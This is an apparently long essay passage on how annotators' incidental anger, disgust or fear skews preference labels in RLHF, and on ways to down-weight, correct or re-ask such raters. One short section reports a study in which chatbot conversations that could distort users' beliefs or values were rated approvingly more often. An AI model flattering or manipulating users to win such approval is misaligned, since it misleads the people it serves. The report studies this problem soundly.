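| Its strength is in proportion | Her emotion scores on milder and graver cases of the same kind | The rater for the order of the cases, and someone else for the right level of emotion |
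| It responds to a feature she names as relevant | Her stated reason, and her reactions to versions with and without that feature | The rater, with an experiment to check her answer |
| It survives correction of factual errors | What she believes about the case, the corrections, and her reaction afterwards | Fact-checkers |

Fit is the hardest to judge without circular reasoning. In *Haters gonna hate*, Bertram (2019) accepts Srinivasan's argument but observes that we need an independent theory of morality to decide which anger is apt. A company that already had such a theory wouldn't need to ask raters about the restaurant owner. The company can avoid part of the problem by checking only the factual conditions, such as whether the owner owed the money and could have paid it. This would identify anger at a wrong that never happened, but it wouldn't show how wrong the owner's conduct was.

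To check whether the annotator's anger is proportionate, the company can compare her own scores across cases. If she scores her anger at 2 for a late refund, 4 for a week's unpaid wages, 6 for two months' and 8 for a year's, it increases with the loss, as it should. If she scores 6 for all four, her anger doesn't reflect how serious the cases are. Comparing her scores with other people's would be less fair, because some raters give high scores to everything.

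A plausible explanation isn't enough to meet the relevance criterion, because raters can be wrong about their own reasons. The company should also show some raters a version of the case without the feature they named, as with the cockroaches. If the annotator says she is angry because the cook went unpaid, raters who give that reason should be much less angry at an owner who paid on time.

This criterion also puts emotions that people can't explain at a disadvantage. Kass thinks repugnance is most valuable where nobody can explain it, and Jaggar says an oppressed person may feel angry before she can say why. Srinivasan likewise accepts that people sometimes don't know what their anger is about. When someone can't give a reason, it would be safer to conclude that evidence is missing than that the emotion is groundless.

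It is easier to check whether the emotion survives learning the facts. Suppose the annotator believes the owner spent the wages on a holiday, when in fact his bank froze his account by mistake and he paid everything the day it reopened. Srinivasan would call the annotator's anger "excused but inapt", because her mistake was excusable but the owner had done nothing wrong. If her anger fades when she learns the truth, the company should use her new judgment.

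But some emotions remain after a person's factual mistakes are corrected, because they never depended on the facts. No information about a gay couple will change the mind of someone who finds them disgusting whatever they do. The company should therefore also check whether *some* change in the facts would reduce the emotion. The annotator's anger passes this check if she would feel little or no anger at an owner who had paid.

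### The criteria applied to three cases

In the second case, a rater is disgusted by a man who eats his dog after it has died, in private and without harming anyone. In the third, a rater compares two answers to a patient considering a routine operation and picks the one that advises against it because the operation frightens her. She thinks it kills one patient in 100, but the true figure (invented for this example) is one in 100,000.

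| | Anger at the withheld wages | Disgust at eating the dead dog | Fear of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Yes, if the owner owed the money and could pay | Disputed, because nobody was harmed | Partly, because the danger is real but tiny |
| Proportion | Yes, if her anger rises with the sum withheld | Unclear without agreement that it is wrong at all | No, because she overestimates the risk a thousandfold |
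| Relevance | Yes, the cook worked and went unpaid | Uncertain, because she may be unable to give a reason | Yes, she names the risk of death |
| Survival | Yes, unless she misread the case | Probably, but perhaps only because no fact could change it | Mostly not, once she learns the true risk |
| Where the positions differ | Srinivasan and the Nussbaum of 2004 would keep it, while the later Nussbaum would discount any wish for revenge | Kass would count it if many people share it, while Nussbaum and Kelly would discount it | Nussbaum would keep it only if it stands up to scrutiny, while Roeser would also look for a moral concern behind it |

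The positions disagree most about the dog. Suppose four raters score the man's act 1 out of 10 for wrongness and the disgusted rater scores it 7. Including her score raises the average by 1.2 points, from 1 to 2.2. That is 30 times the effect of correcting the annotator's 8 for an average amount of incidental emotion, which lowered the group's average penalty by 0.04.

The fear case shows why a company might keep part of a judgment. Once the rater knows the true risk, she may still dislike the answer that recommends surgery, because it tells the patient not to bother the surgeon with questions. Her remaining fear is then about consent, and she has noticed a real fault in the answer. If the company had discarded her judgment because she had the risk wrong, it would have missed that fault.

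### Berker's objection

Several of these tests depend on knowing which features of a case matter morally. Berker's main objection to Singer and Greene concerns the same step. He reconstructs their best argument roughly as follows:

1. The emotion behind a judgment responds to a certain feature, such as whether the violence is close up.
2. That feature is morally irrelevant.
3. So the judgment carries no moral weight.

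The second step is a moral judgment, so brain scans can't establish it. Berker argues that once you accept it, the argument is just as strong without any mention of emotion. If a rater wants a heavier penalty because the restaurant owner has a foreign accent, her reason is bad whether she is furious or calm. Singer and Greene must therefore either rely on a moral judgment about which features matter, which makes the brain scans unnecessary, or fall back on bad arguments such as "emotions are unreliable".

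Singer had already accepted part of this when he wrote that Greene's data could not prove any moral view without further moral argument. Greene replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that scientific findings can still change our moral views when we combine them with moral assumptions. An experiment might show that the accent affects raters who sincerely deny it, and nearly everyone would then agree to discount its effect. Berker himself accepts that neuroscience can offer clues about what our judgments respond to.

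That reply works only if the experimenters have identified the right feature. Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference in itself whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance, but he denies that this distinction explains the trolley judgments. He cites a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Pushing the turntable saves them but crushes a bystander. This counts as close-up harm under Greene's original definition, yet Kamm judges it permissible, and Greene has since admitted that the definition doesn't work. A company could make a similar mistake if it concluded that raters favour the cook because he is likeable, when they are responding to how badly he needs his wages.

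Dale and Saad offer a more modest way to use debunking arguments. Even an unsound argument can reasonably affect how confident we are in a moral view, if misleading evidence supports the argument. This suggests that a company unsure whether disgust is ever good evidence should give a disgusted judgment less weight instead of discarding it. The company would still need a moral view about how much less weight to give it.

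Berker also points out that discrediting one set of judgments doesn't vindicate the others, which may have their own faults. Perhaps the four calm raters gave the owner a 6 because they never considered how the cook would pay his rent. The company would miss such errors if it tested only emotional judgments, so it should apply the relevance test to calm judgments as well.

Of the four criteria, fit is the most directly open to Berker's objection, because somebody has to decide whether the owner's conduct was really wrong. The objection also applies to proportion when the company decides how much anger a case deserves, but much less when it only checks whether a rater's anger rises with the amount withheld. The relevance criterion avoids the objection as long as the rater decides what is relevant. If she says the owner's accent is relevant and the company overrules her, the company is making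 the moral judgment itself, though few people would object.

The criterion of whether a judgment survives correction is the least affected, because bank records can show whether the bank froze the owner's account. But the disgust at the man who ate his dog could easily survive every correction. To exclude that judgment, the company has to rely on another criterion, and probably on its own view of whether a harmless act can be wrong.

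## Computing the weight or the correction

Once the company decides how far to trust the annotator's anger, it has to turn that decision into numbers a training program can use. Her penalty rating is easy to adjust, because the company can subtract a fraction of a point from her 8. Her choice between the two drafts is harder to adjust, because she either clicked on the harsher draft or she didn't. The company can change how much the click counts, or it can include her anger in its model of why she clicked.

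### A choice model that includes the rater's state

Most preference training uses the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, the formula given earlier, in which an annotator's choice depends on the difference between the values of the two drafts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains where the formula comes from. The annotator is assumed to add a new random error to each draft's value every time she compares two drafts, then pick the one with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

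Adding the rater's state s requires two more terms:

P(harsher draft | s) = σ( β(s) × [Δ + b(s)] )

Here Δ is the value of the harsher draft minus the value of the milder one, and β(s) measures how closely her choices follow those values. The larger her random errors, the smaller β is, and at β = 0 her choice doesn't depend on the drafts' values at all. b(s) is a push towards the harsher draft that is unrelated to its value. For a calm rater, β is 1 and b is 0.

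Versions with β alone are common. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this "Boltzmann-rational" model as the usual way to represent human feedback, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar term for how committed annotators are to the task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model is more general, since it lets a rater's state change her scores in any way. Splitting the change into β and b is less flexible, but it helps a company decide how to respond to the change.

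The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0, 60% to 0.41 and 80% to 1.39. The table below uses this conversion to show how different states would change the choices in two cases, if 60% of calm raters pick the harsher draft in the wage case and 30% do in the case of the landlord who kept a deposit.

| What the state does | β | b | Harsher draft, wage case | Harsher draft, deposit case |
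|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (calm) | 1 | 0 | 60% | 30% |
| Adds noise | 0.5 | 0 | 55% | 40% |
| Makes raters more decisive | 2 | 0 | 69% | 16% |
| Pushes them towards harshness | 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 41% |

In the wage case, calm raters favour the harsher draft, so angry raters who are harsher look almost the same as angry raters who are more decisive. In the deposit case, calm raters don't favour the harsher draft, and harsher raters look almost the same as noisier ones. The company therefore needs both kinds of case to estimate β and b separately.

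### When to down-weight, correct or do neither

If anger only adds noise, the company should give the judgment less weight. A label's information about Δ is proportional to β² when opinion is fairly evenly divided, so a label from a rater with β = 0.5 carries about a quarter as much information as a calm one. Noisy labels also pull the group towards 50–50. If 30% of the labels in the wage case were this noisy, the group would choose the harsher draft 58.5% of the time instead of 60%. Giving the noisy labels a quarter of the normal weight raises this to 59.5%.

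If anger pushes choices in one direction, down-weighting makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. If a fraction f of the labels come from angry raters, anger shifts their choices by δ, and the company gives their labels a weight of w, the error in the group's result is

δ × wf / (1 − f + wf)

In the earlier example, with a fifth of the raters angry and a shift of 15 percentage points, giving the angry raters' judgments half weight reduces the error from 3 points to 1.7, and quarter weight reduces it to 0.9. Only a weight of zero removes the error, but then the company learns nothing from those raters.

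Down-weighting also fails completely when everyone shares the push. If a whole team has just read the same distressing prompts, f is 1 and the error stays at δ whatever weight the company chooses. Excluding the angry labels would leave no data. A correction could still work if the company knows the size of the push from another source.

Anger might instead help a rater see something her calm colleagues missed, such as how the cook fed his family for two months. The harsher draft is then worth more than they thought, so the difference belongs in Δ and the company should neither down-weight nor correct her choice. But a rater whom anger had merely made harsher could make exactly the same choices, so the company can't tell insight from bias by fitting the model to the labels.

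### How a shared push reaches the trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk get the earlier figure of 0.12 from the same Bradley–Terry formula. When a push moves the group's preference from 0.50 to 0.53, the reward model has to match the new log-odds, so the difference between the two drafts' scores grows by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12

The same three-point shift would change the score difference more if the raters had nearly agreed to begin with. Moving a preference from 0.90 to 0.93 changes the difference by 0.39, more than three times as much, because log-odds change faster as a probability gets close to 0 or 1.

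A shift in one pair of drafts might not matter much, because a reward model learns from many pairs and can't fit each one perfectly. A shift that recurs across similar prompts is more dangerous. If angry raters favour prosecution in cases about wages, deposits and unpaid bills, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to drafts that recommend it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that neural networks often cope well with random errors in their labels, but that they learn consistent ones.

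Correlation between raters' states makes the average push harder to measure, though no larger. In the earlier example of 1,000 clustered raters who provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, the standard error for a preference near 50% rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. A three-point push would then be too small to distinguish from sampling error, but the reward model would still learn it.

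The usual test of a reward model, which checks how well it predicts labels held back from training, wouldn't reveal the push either. If raters in the same emotional state also supplied those labels, a model that has learned the push will score better than one that hasn't. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help, because its preferences may contain a similar push, which the next model would then learn.

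These figures are illustrative, not measured. If anger had only the average effect experimenters have found for disgust, the score difference would grow by about 0.04. With the training penalty λ still at 0.1, the odds of the harsher draft would rise by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3.3.

### Four ways to adjust the training data

Under **exclusion**, the company deletes the labels it attributes to angry raters and trains on the rest. This is the simplest method and doesn't require an estimate of the push. But it discards whatever the angry raters got right, and it also discards calm raters' labels when the detector misidentifies them as angry. With the detector described earlier, 90 of the 150 deleted labels would come from calm people.

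**A weight inside the training loss.** The loss is a measure of how badly the reward model predicts the labels, and training tries to make it as small as possible. With a weight wᵢ for each label i, it is

loss = −Σ wᵢ ln σ( r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ) )

A label with a weight of 0.5 has half its usual influence on training, and one with a weight of 0 has none. The same weights work in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method that skips the reward model.

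Some recent methods use a scale with a different meaning. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) treats w as the probability that a label matches the rater's true preference rather than its opposite. A label counts fully at 1, carries no information at 0.5, and counts in reverse at 0. A designer who entered 0 to ignore an angry rater would therefore train the system on the opposite of the rater's choice.

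**A noise level for each rater and state.** Here the company estimates β from the data. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker a β between −1, for someone who always works against the true values, and 1, for an ideal annotator. The program estimates the β values with the rewards held fixed, then the rewards with the β values held fixed, and repeats until the results settle.

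The data can't determine the scale of the rewards or of β, because doubling every reward and halving every β gives exactly the same predictions. Shejole and colleagues therefore standardise the rewards after each round. A company interested in anger could give each rater one β for calm sessions and another for angry ones, and set the average calm β to 1. That would double the number of β values to estimate, and methods of this kind did somewhat worse in Shejole and colleagues' simulations when there were few comparisons to learn from.

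**An estimated state term.** To correct for a push, the company has to estimate b(s). It also has to say what the push is towards, because "anger favours the first draft" makes no sense when the order of the drafts is arbitrary. It could score each draft for harshness, h, and use

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( v(y) − v(y′) + b(s) × [h(y) − h(y′)] )

where v is the value of a draft to a calm rater. The procedure would have four steps:

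1. Record with each label how much anger the rater brought to the session.
2. Score both drafts for harshness.
3. Estimate the values, the effect of anger and each rater's usual harshness together.
4. Set anger to a chosen reference state, and train the system on the values that remain.

If the company accounts for each rater's usual harshness, it estimates the effect of anger by comparing the same person's judgments on angry and calm days. Otherwise, it could conclude that anger made some raters strict when they are usually strict and also often angry.

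Existing models contain terms like this, though for other biases. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, which estimates each rater's bias towards the members of a group, and FactorBT, which allows for irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, gives each annotator both an offset and a slope, much like b and β. It restricts the offset to between −3 and 3 and the slope to between 0.5 and 2, so that the model can't account for contradictory answers by giving one annotator extreme values. A company correcting for anger would probably want similar limits.

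*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separates what an annotator intends from outside factors that flip her choice, and lets the chance of a flip depend on features of the comparison. A recorded anger score could be one of those features, though the paper's model isn't about emotion. Luo and colleagues warn that such a method gives consistent results only if its model of the flips is right.

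The company probably can't skip the first step and infer the raters' states from their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparisons between two outputs can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more. The same problem seems likely to arise with hidden states.

### Choosing the reference state

The state term, b, measures only differences between states. Adding 0.3 to the value of harshness and subtracting 0.3 from b in every state would leave all the model's predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine in which state b is zero, so the designers have to choose that state.

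Calm is a suitable baseline when correcting for anger that has nothing to do with the case. But if the company records only a total anger score, correcting everyone's judgments to that baseline also removes the effect of anger the restaurant owner caused. The system would then learn what people think of wage theft when it doesn't bother them, which is an odd standard for moral judgment.

Each rater's usual state is a better starting point. If a rater is always a little irritable, the company would correct her judgments only on days when she was angrier than usual. It could refine this by removing only the effect of the extra anger she brought with her, and not her reaction to the case. But that depends on how much of her anger is incidental, and estimates of that share ranged from 33% to 67% in the earlier calculation.

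Designers could also choose a state that few raters are in when they start work, such as having just listened to the cook describe those two months. This would make sense if they thought people judge wage theft best after hearing from a victim. It would also be a substantial moral choice, and a correction term could easily hide it.

Leaving the judgments uncorrected is also a choice about which emotional states count. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that RLHF already settles the question "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" without anyone asking it. The standard becomes whatever mixture of states the raters happened to be in, which may include strain that nobody would have chosen as a standard.

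### Experiments on unreliable labels

No published experiment has tested these methods on angry raters. *PORT* (2026) divides the growing literature on training with unreliable labels into methods that treat every label as somewhat uncertain, those that filter out suspect labels and those that give labels different weights. Most of this literature concerns errors such as misclicks, carelessness and spam.

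*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while training the language model. For each label, it calculates the probability that the label is correct, given the model's current predictions and the annotator's record so far. It weights the label by that probability and updates the annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels.

One test of the method used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. Llama 3 8B trained with the method won 41.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 36.7% after ordinary DPO, and Mistral 7B improved from 28.8% to 31.8%. A language model judged the comparisons, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length. The method put most annotators in a reliable majority and reduced the weight of a smaller group.

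That is a useful gain, but the method assumes that a single noise-free preference lies behind each label. An annotator who often disagrees with the others for good moral reasons would therefore look unreliable. The higher win rates show that a language model chose the resulting answers more often, which isn't evidence that the down-weighted annotators were wrong.

The method could also amplify the effect of anger. Suppose the model currently gives the harsher draft in the wage case a 60% chance of being the true preference, and the starting assumption is that every rater is right 90% of the time, as in Cao and colleagues' main experiments. By their formula, a rater who picks the harsher draft has a 93% chance of being correct, and one who picks the milder draft has an 86% chance. If 80% of angry raters and 60% of calm ones pick the harsher draft, the angry group's average reliability is 92%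 and the calm group's is 90%. The program would treat the angry raters as slightly more reliable because their anger pushed them towards the majority's choice.

Luo and colleagues tested their reliability weights on a small language model and 19,852 comparisons, some of which they had reversed at random. They compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good.

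| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | With reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The weights clearly help against random errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a rival method that can flip suspect labels or treat them as ties, and that method did about as well in the same test. Luo and colleagues' method was less good at identifying which labels were wrong, since it flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others.

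Luo and colleagues simulated two kinds of labeling error. In one set of simulations they reversed labels at random, and in the other they tied the reversals to a feature that was irrelevant to the true preference. Random reversals resemble an emotional state that adds noise, while anger may be more like the second kind of error, which biases judgments systematically. They measured how far the direction of the learned preferences was from the true direction, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

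| Training method | Random reversals | Reversals tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Reliability weights | 0.378 | 0.566 |
| Training on the true labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |

Reversals tied to a feature did much more damage, and the weights repaired only about 6% of it. The method reduced the total error by more, from 0.666 to 0.526, but mostly by getting the strength of the preferences right rather than their direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of labels with this kind of error can mislead the initial fit on which their guarantees depend. These discouraging results are probably the most relevant in the literature for a company worried about angry raters.

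Any program is also limited in what it can learn from a single label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, even a program given the exact true preferences would misclassify it with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the log-odds of the true preference. When calm raters split 60–40, as in the wage case, the error rate is 40%. The rate is lower on questions where nearly everyone agrees, but designers need the least help with those.

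On data without artificial errors, the gains from modelling reliability can be small. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. Their method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.6% against 68.0%. Its advantage was much larger when they added fake spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workers. They could check every result against people's real ages or standard reading levels, but there is no such answer for how harshly to punish a restaurant owner.

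*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives each expert a positive, zero or negative trust value and reverses the choices of experts with negative values. In artificial tests, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when most of the experts were reliable. It needs that majority because reversing all the rewards and all the trust values together fits the data equally well.

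Reversing someone's choices makes sense when a saboteur is comparing simulated robots, but it is hard to justify for moral judgments. People who consistently want heavier penalties than the majority could end up with negative trust, and the system would then learn from the opposite of what they said.

### A hundred labels and four answers

An invented dataset illustrates the choice of method. In it, 100 raters compare the two drafts in the wage case. Of the 70 calm raters, 42 (60%) pick the harsher draft, as do 24 (80%) of the 30 angry raters. The last column shows the score difference that a reward model would learn if it fitted each result exactly.

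| Treatment | Calculation | Choosing the harsher draft | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the labels | (42 + 24) / 100 | 66% | 0.66 |
| Give angry labels half weight | (42 + 12) / (70 + 15) | 63.5% | 0.56 |
| Exclude angry labels | 42 / 70 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Correct angry labels by 0.5 | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70.8% | 63.2% | 0.54 |

To apply the correction, the company converts the angry group's 80% to log-odds of 1.39, subtracts 0.5 to get 0.89, and converts that back to 70.8%. If it instead built the 0.5 into the model and fitted one set of values to both groups, it would get 62.8%.

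Training can magnify the small gap between 60% and 66%. With λ at 0.1, pooling the labels instead of excluding the angry ones would multiply the odds of the harsher draft by about 13. But one pair of drafts and 100 raters are too few to settle which figure is right. The 95% confidence interval for the calm raters alone runs from about 49% to 71%, which covers all four answers. The choice of method matters mainly because the company would apply it to thousands of pairs.

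Half weight and the correction give nearly the same result here, but only by coincidence. If the angry raters had picked the harsher draft 60% of the time, as the calm ones did, half weight would leave the result at 60%, but the correction would lower it to 56.3%. This is because the correction assumes that these raters would have been milder than everyone else without their anger.

The company also needs a basis for the 0.5 correction. The two groups differ by 0.98 on the log-odds scale. Subtracting the whole difference would give 60%, the same as excluding the angry raters, and would assume that the groups would have agreed if nobody had been angry. To find out how much of the difference anger caused, the company needs other evidence, such as the same raters' choices on calm days. A correction of 0.5 is already large, since the average effect of disgust in experiments corresponds to only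 about 0.18, which would give 65.1%.

If the raters are angry about traffic or arguments at home, the best answer depends on evidence of how much of the gap that anger caused. If it caused the whole gap, 60% is right. If a careful comparison with calm days shows that anger shifted the judgments by 0.5, 63.2% is better, because the rest of the gap reflects the raters' own views.

Suppose instead that the 30 angry raters have gone unpaid themselves, and that their anger comes from the restaurant owner's behaviour. The labels are the same, but pooling is now the best of the four treatments. The angry raters' choices reflect what they know about losing two months' wages, so there is no push to remove. Excluding them is the worst option, because it discards everyone with first-hand experience and keeps only people who have to imagine it.

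Even 66% might need adjusting, depending on what the company wants to know. If it wants the general public's view, and only 10% of the public have ever gone unpaid, it should weight the two groups by their real shares, which gives 62%. This gives people with first-hand experience less influence because the sample has too many of them, not because they are angry. If the company wants evidence of how serious wage theft is, 66% could be too low, because the 70 people without experience outvote the 30 with it. Counting the experienced raters twice would give 69%. If the raters have authority to decide the question, the result stays at 66%, whatever made them angry.

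Some of the 30 may also be thinking of their own former employers and want this owner punished for what someone else did. That part of their anger would be a push, and correcting for it could be reasonable. To estimate the correction, the company would have to record what each rater was angry about and whether she had ever gone unpaid.

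## Re-asking the rater

To correct the annotator's 8, the company needs to know what she would have entered if she had been calm. It can try to find out by giving her the wage case again on Thursday. If she then enters a 6, the company can't conclude that Monday's anger added two points, because people often answer the same moral question differently on different days, even when nothing obvious has happened to them in between.

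### How often people change their answers anyway

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

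On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who picked the same patient in eight answers out of ten would score 20%. People were most consistent on the two easiest pairs, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, and when they considered more features.

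A company that asks only twice should expect answers to change more often than these percentages, because either answer could be the unusual one. If each answer independently has a 6% chance of being unusual, the two will differ 11% of the time. With a 20% chance, they will differ 32% of the time. The real figures would be somewhat lower, since some people change their answers much more often than others.

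*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller experiments of the same kind, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger one, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time on pairs that divided opinion, and 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Only five participants were consistent on all six repeated pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over their unusual answers (on one pair, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for their usual answer).

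Neither team tried to make participants angry. Some may have had a bad day during the study, but answers changed most often when the choice was hard. The wage case is hard too, since calm raters split 60–40 over the two drafts. So if the annotator changes her answer on Thursday, that doesn't show that anger produced the first one.

### What a delay does

Economists have used the ultimatum game to study delay. One player proposes how to split €10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, partly because unfair offers make them angry.

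In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) ran the ultimatum game with 168 students. Half of the responders decided at once, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Without the delay, nobody accepted €1 and 16% accepted €2. With it, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. The effect is large, but each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers. The two conditions also used different people, so the experiment tested a delay before the first answer, not the effect of asking the same person again.

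Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) asked the same people twice in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*. In their online experiment with 1,250 participants, every responder received an email 24 hours after deciding that gave them a chance to change their decision. Some played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with €500 prizes. The table shows the responders who were offered two of the ten euros or tickets.

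| | Cash | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Responders with this offer | 94 | 112 |
| Rejected it at first | 40 (43%) | 31 (28%) |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |
| Rejected it in the end | 37 (39%) | 23 (21%) |

Rejections fell significantly only in the lottery version, where participants apparently felt that more was at stake. Even there, they fell far less than in Grimm and Mengel's experiment. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because people don't like to contradict a decision they have already made. If so, when the annotator reports at nine o'clock that she is furious, the company might do better to postpone the wage case than to ask her about it right away and then again on Thursday.

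The later decisions weren't obviously better. Nine of the eleven lottery players who switched to accepting said something like two tickets were better than none. One responder said of the second decision, "I thought of nothing but myself." Rawls wanted to exclude judgments from people who stand to gain, so by that standard the calmer answer was worse. The annotator gains nothing from either draft, so it is risky to apply these results to her.

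In other experiments, researchers told people to think carefully about trolley-type dilemmas, or gave them very little time to answer. On average, neither made much difference to their verdicts. Those experiments mostly tested whether people would sacrifice one person to save several, so reflection could still affect how harshly people punish. But the company shouldn't assume that telling the annotator to think again will remove the effect of her anger.

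### Ratings that users later revise

Users of AI systems also change their minds about answers they have rated. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a two-week study in which eight people rated their own conversations with language models and later rated 71 of them again. Trust was the only quality on which the two ratings differed significantly (p = 0.045), and most of the changes were downwards. With so few people and several qualities tested, the result could be due to chance.

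The reasons people gave are more informative. Some had run the code or tried the idea the model suggested, and others had come across something that made them reconsider, such as a work message. This new information, rather than a change in mood, probably made their second ratings better.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

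Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues did not have users rate the same conversation twice, so nobody knows how many of the approving users came to regret their rating. Still, the regret over sent messages is a reason to re-ask people who were delighted as well as people who were angry. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer about a quarrel with her sister, the company could ask her to rate it again after the two have spoken.

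### Running the second question

The company should choose whom to re-ask by their reported state, not by their answer. If it re-asked everyone who gave the restaurant owner an 8 or more, the second ratings would be lower on average even if nobody had been angry, because some of the high ratings were high by chance.

The wait has to be long enough for the anger to fade and for the annotator to forget her exact answer. Asking "are you sure?" straight away achieves little. When Boerstler and colleagues had participants in their larger study confirm each choice, the participants changed it less than 2% of the time, but the same people changed far more of their answers over two weeks. A wait of a day or two seems reasonable.

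A longer wait also has problems. In Keswani and colleagues' data, a person's patterns of choices in two sessions tended to be less similar the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Raters also drop out, and only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. If the angriest raters are the most likely to quit, the second answers will come from an unusually calm group.

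On Thursday, the company asks the annotator about her mood again, because she may still be angry. It then gives her the same case again, with the same facts, drafts and rating scale, but mixes it in with new cases and puts the two drafts in random order. To test the effect of something other than her state, it can change one more thing, ideally for a random half of the raters.

| What changes | What a different answer suggests | Complication |
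|---|---|---|
| Only her state | Her anger may have affected the first answer | She may have changed her answer anyway |
| The wording, from "robbed" to "withheld" | She was reacting to the language | The two versions may not mean quite the same |
| A fact, such as the bank's freezing of the owner's account | Her first answer relied on a mistake | It is now a different case |
| A prompt to give the best reason for each draft | She had overlooked something | Having to give reasons also makes her feel accountable |

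### Re-asking calm raters too

Suppose the company re-asks 100 raters who were angry and 100 who were calm, and 18 of the angry raters and 12 of the calm ones change their choice of draft. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 12 of the angry raters would have changed anyway. Anger can account for only the other six, a third of the angry raters' changes, and the company can't tell which six they are.

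The direction of the changes also matters. If ordinary inconsistency is the only cause, about as many raters should switch one way as the other.

| | Changed | From harsher to milder | From milder to harsher | Net move to the milder draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm raters | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Angry raters, if anger makes people harsher | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Angry raters, if anger only adds noise | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

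Both rows for angry raters have the same number of changes, but only the first shows a push that a correction could remove.

The two groups also have to judge the same cases. Suppose anger has no effect, and raters change 6% of their answers to easy cases and 20% of their answers to hard ones. If 86% of the angry raters' cases were hard and only 43% of the calm raters' were, the angry raters would still change 18% of their answers and the calm raters 12%. This could easily happen, because cases that make people angry may also be hard to judge.

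With 100 raters per group, the six-point difference could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 16. The company would need about 550 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

A test that relied on the imperfect detector described earlier would need far more second answers, because 60% of the judgments that detector flags come from calm people. The flagged group would change 14.4% of its answers and the unflagged group 12.3%. The difference would shrink from six points to about two, and detecting it would take roughly 4,000 second answers from each group.

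The company also has to re-ask calm raters. If it re-asked only angry raters, they would soon notice that the second question came after they had admitted to being upset. They might take it as a sign that the company disapproved of their answer and choose the milder draft, or they might stop reporting their anger. Oechssler and colleagues avoided this by telling responders that everyone would get a second chance, whatever they had decided. The company could do the same by re-asking a random sample of all its raters and explaining this in advance.

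The cash version of their experiment also shows how misleading it can be to re-ask only one side. If they had emailed only the people who rejected the offer, and the same nine had switched, rejections would have appeared to fall from 43% to 33%. But six people who had accepted switched to rejecting, so rejections actually fell only to 39%.

### Choosing between conflicting answers

Once the annotator has given both an 8 and a 6, the company has to decide what to do with them. Keswani and colleagues raise this question about preferences that change over time and think the answer depends on why the preference changed. The table compares four simple rules, first for a rater who was angry on Monday and then for one who was angry on Thursday.

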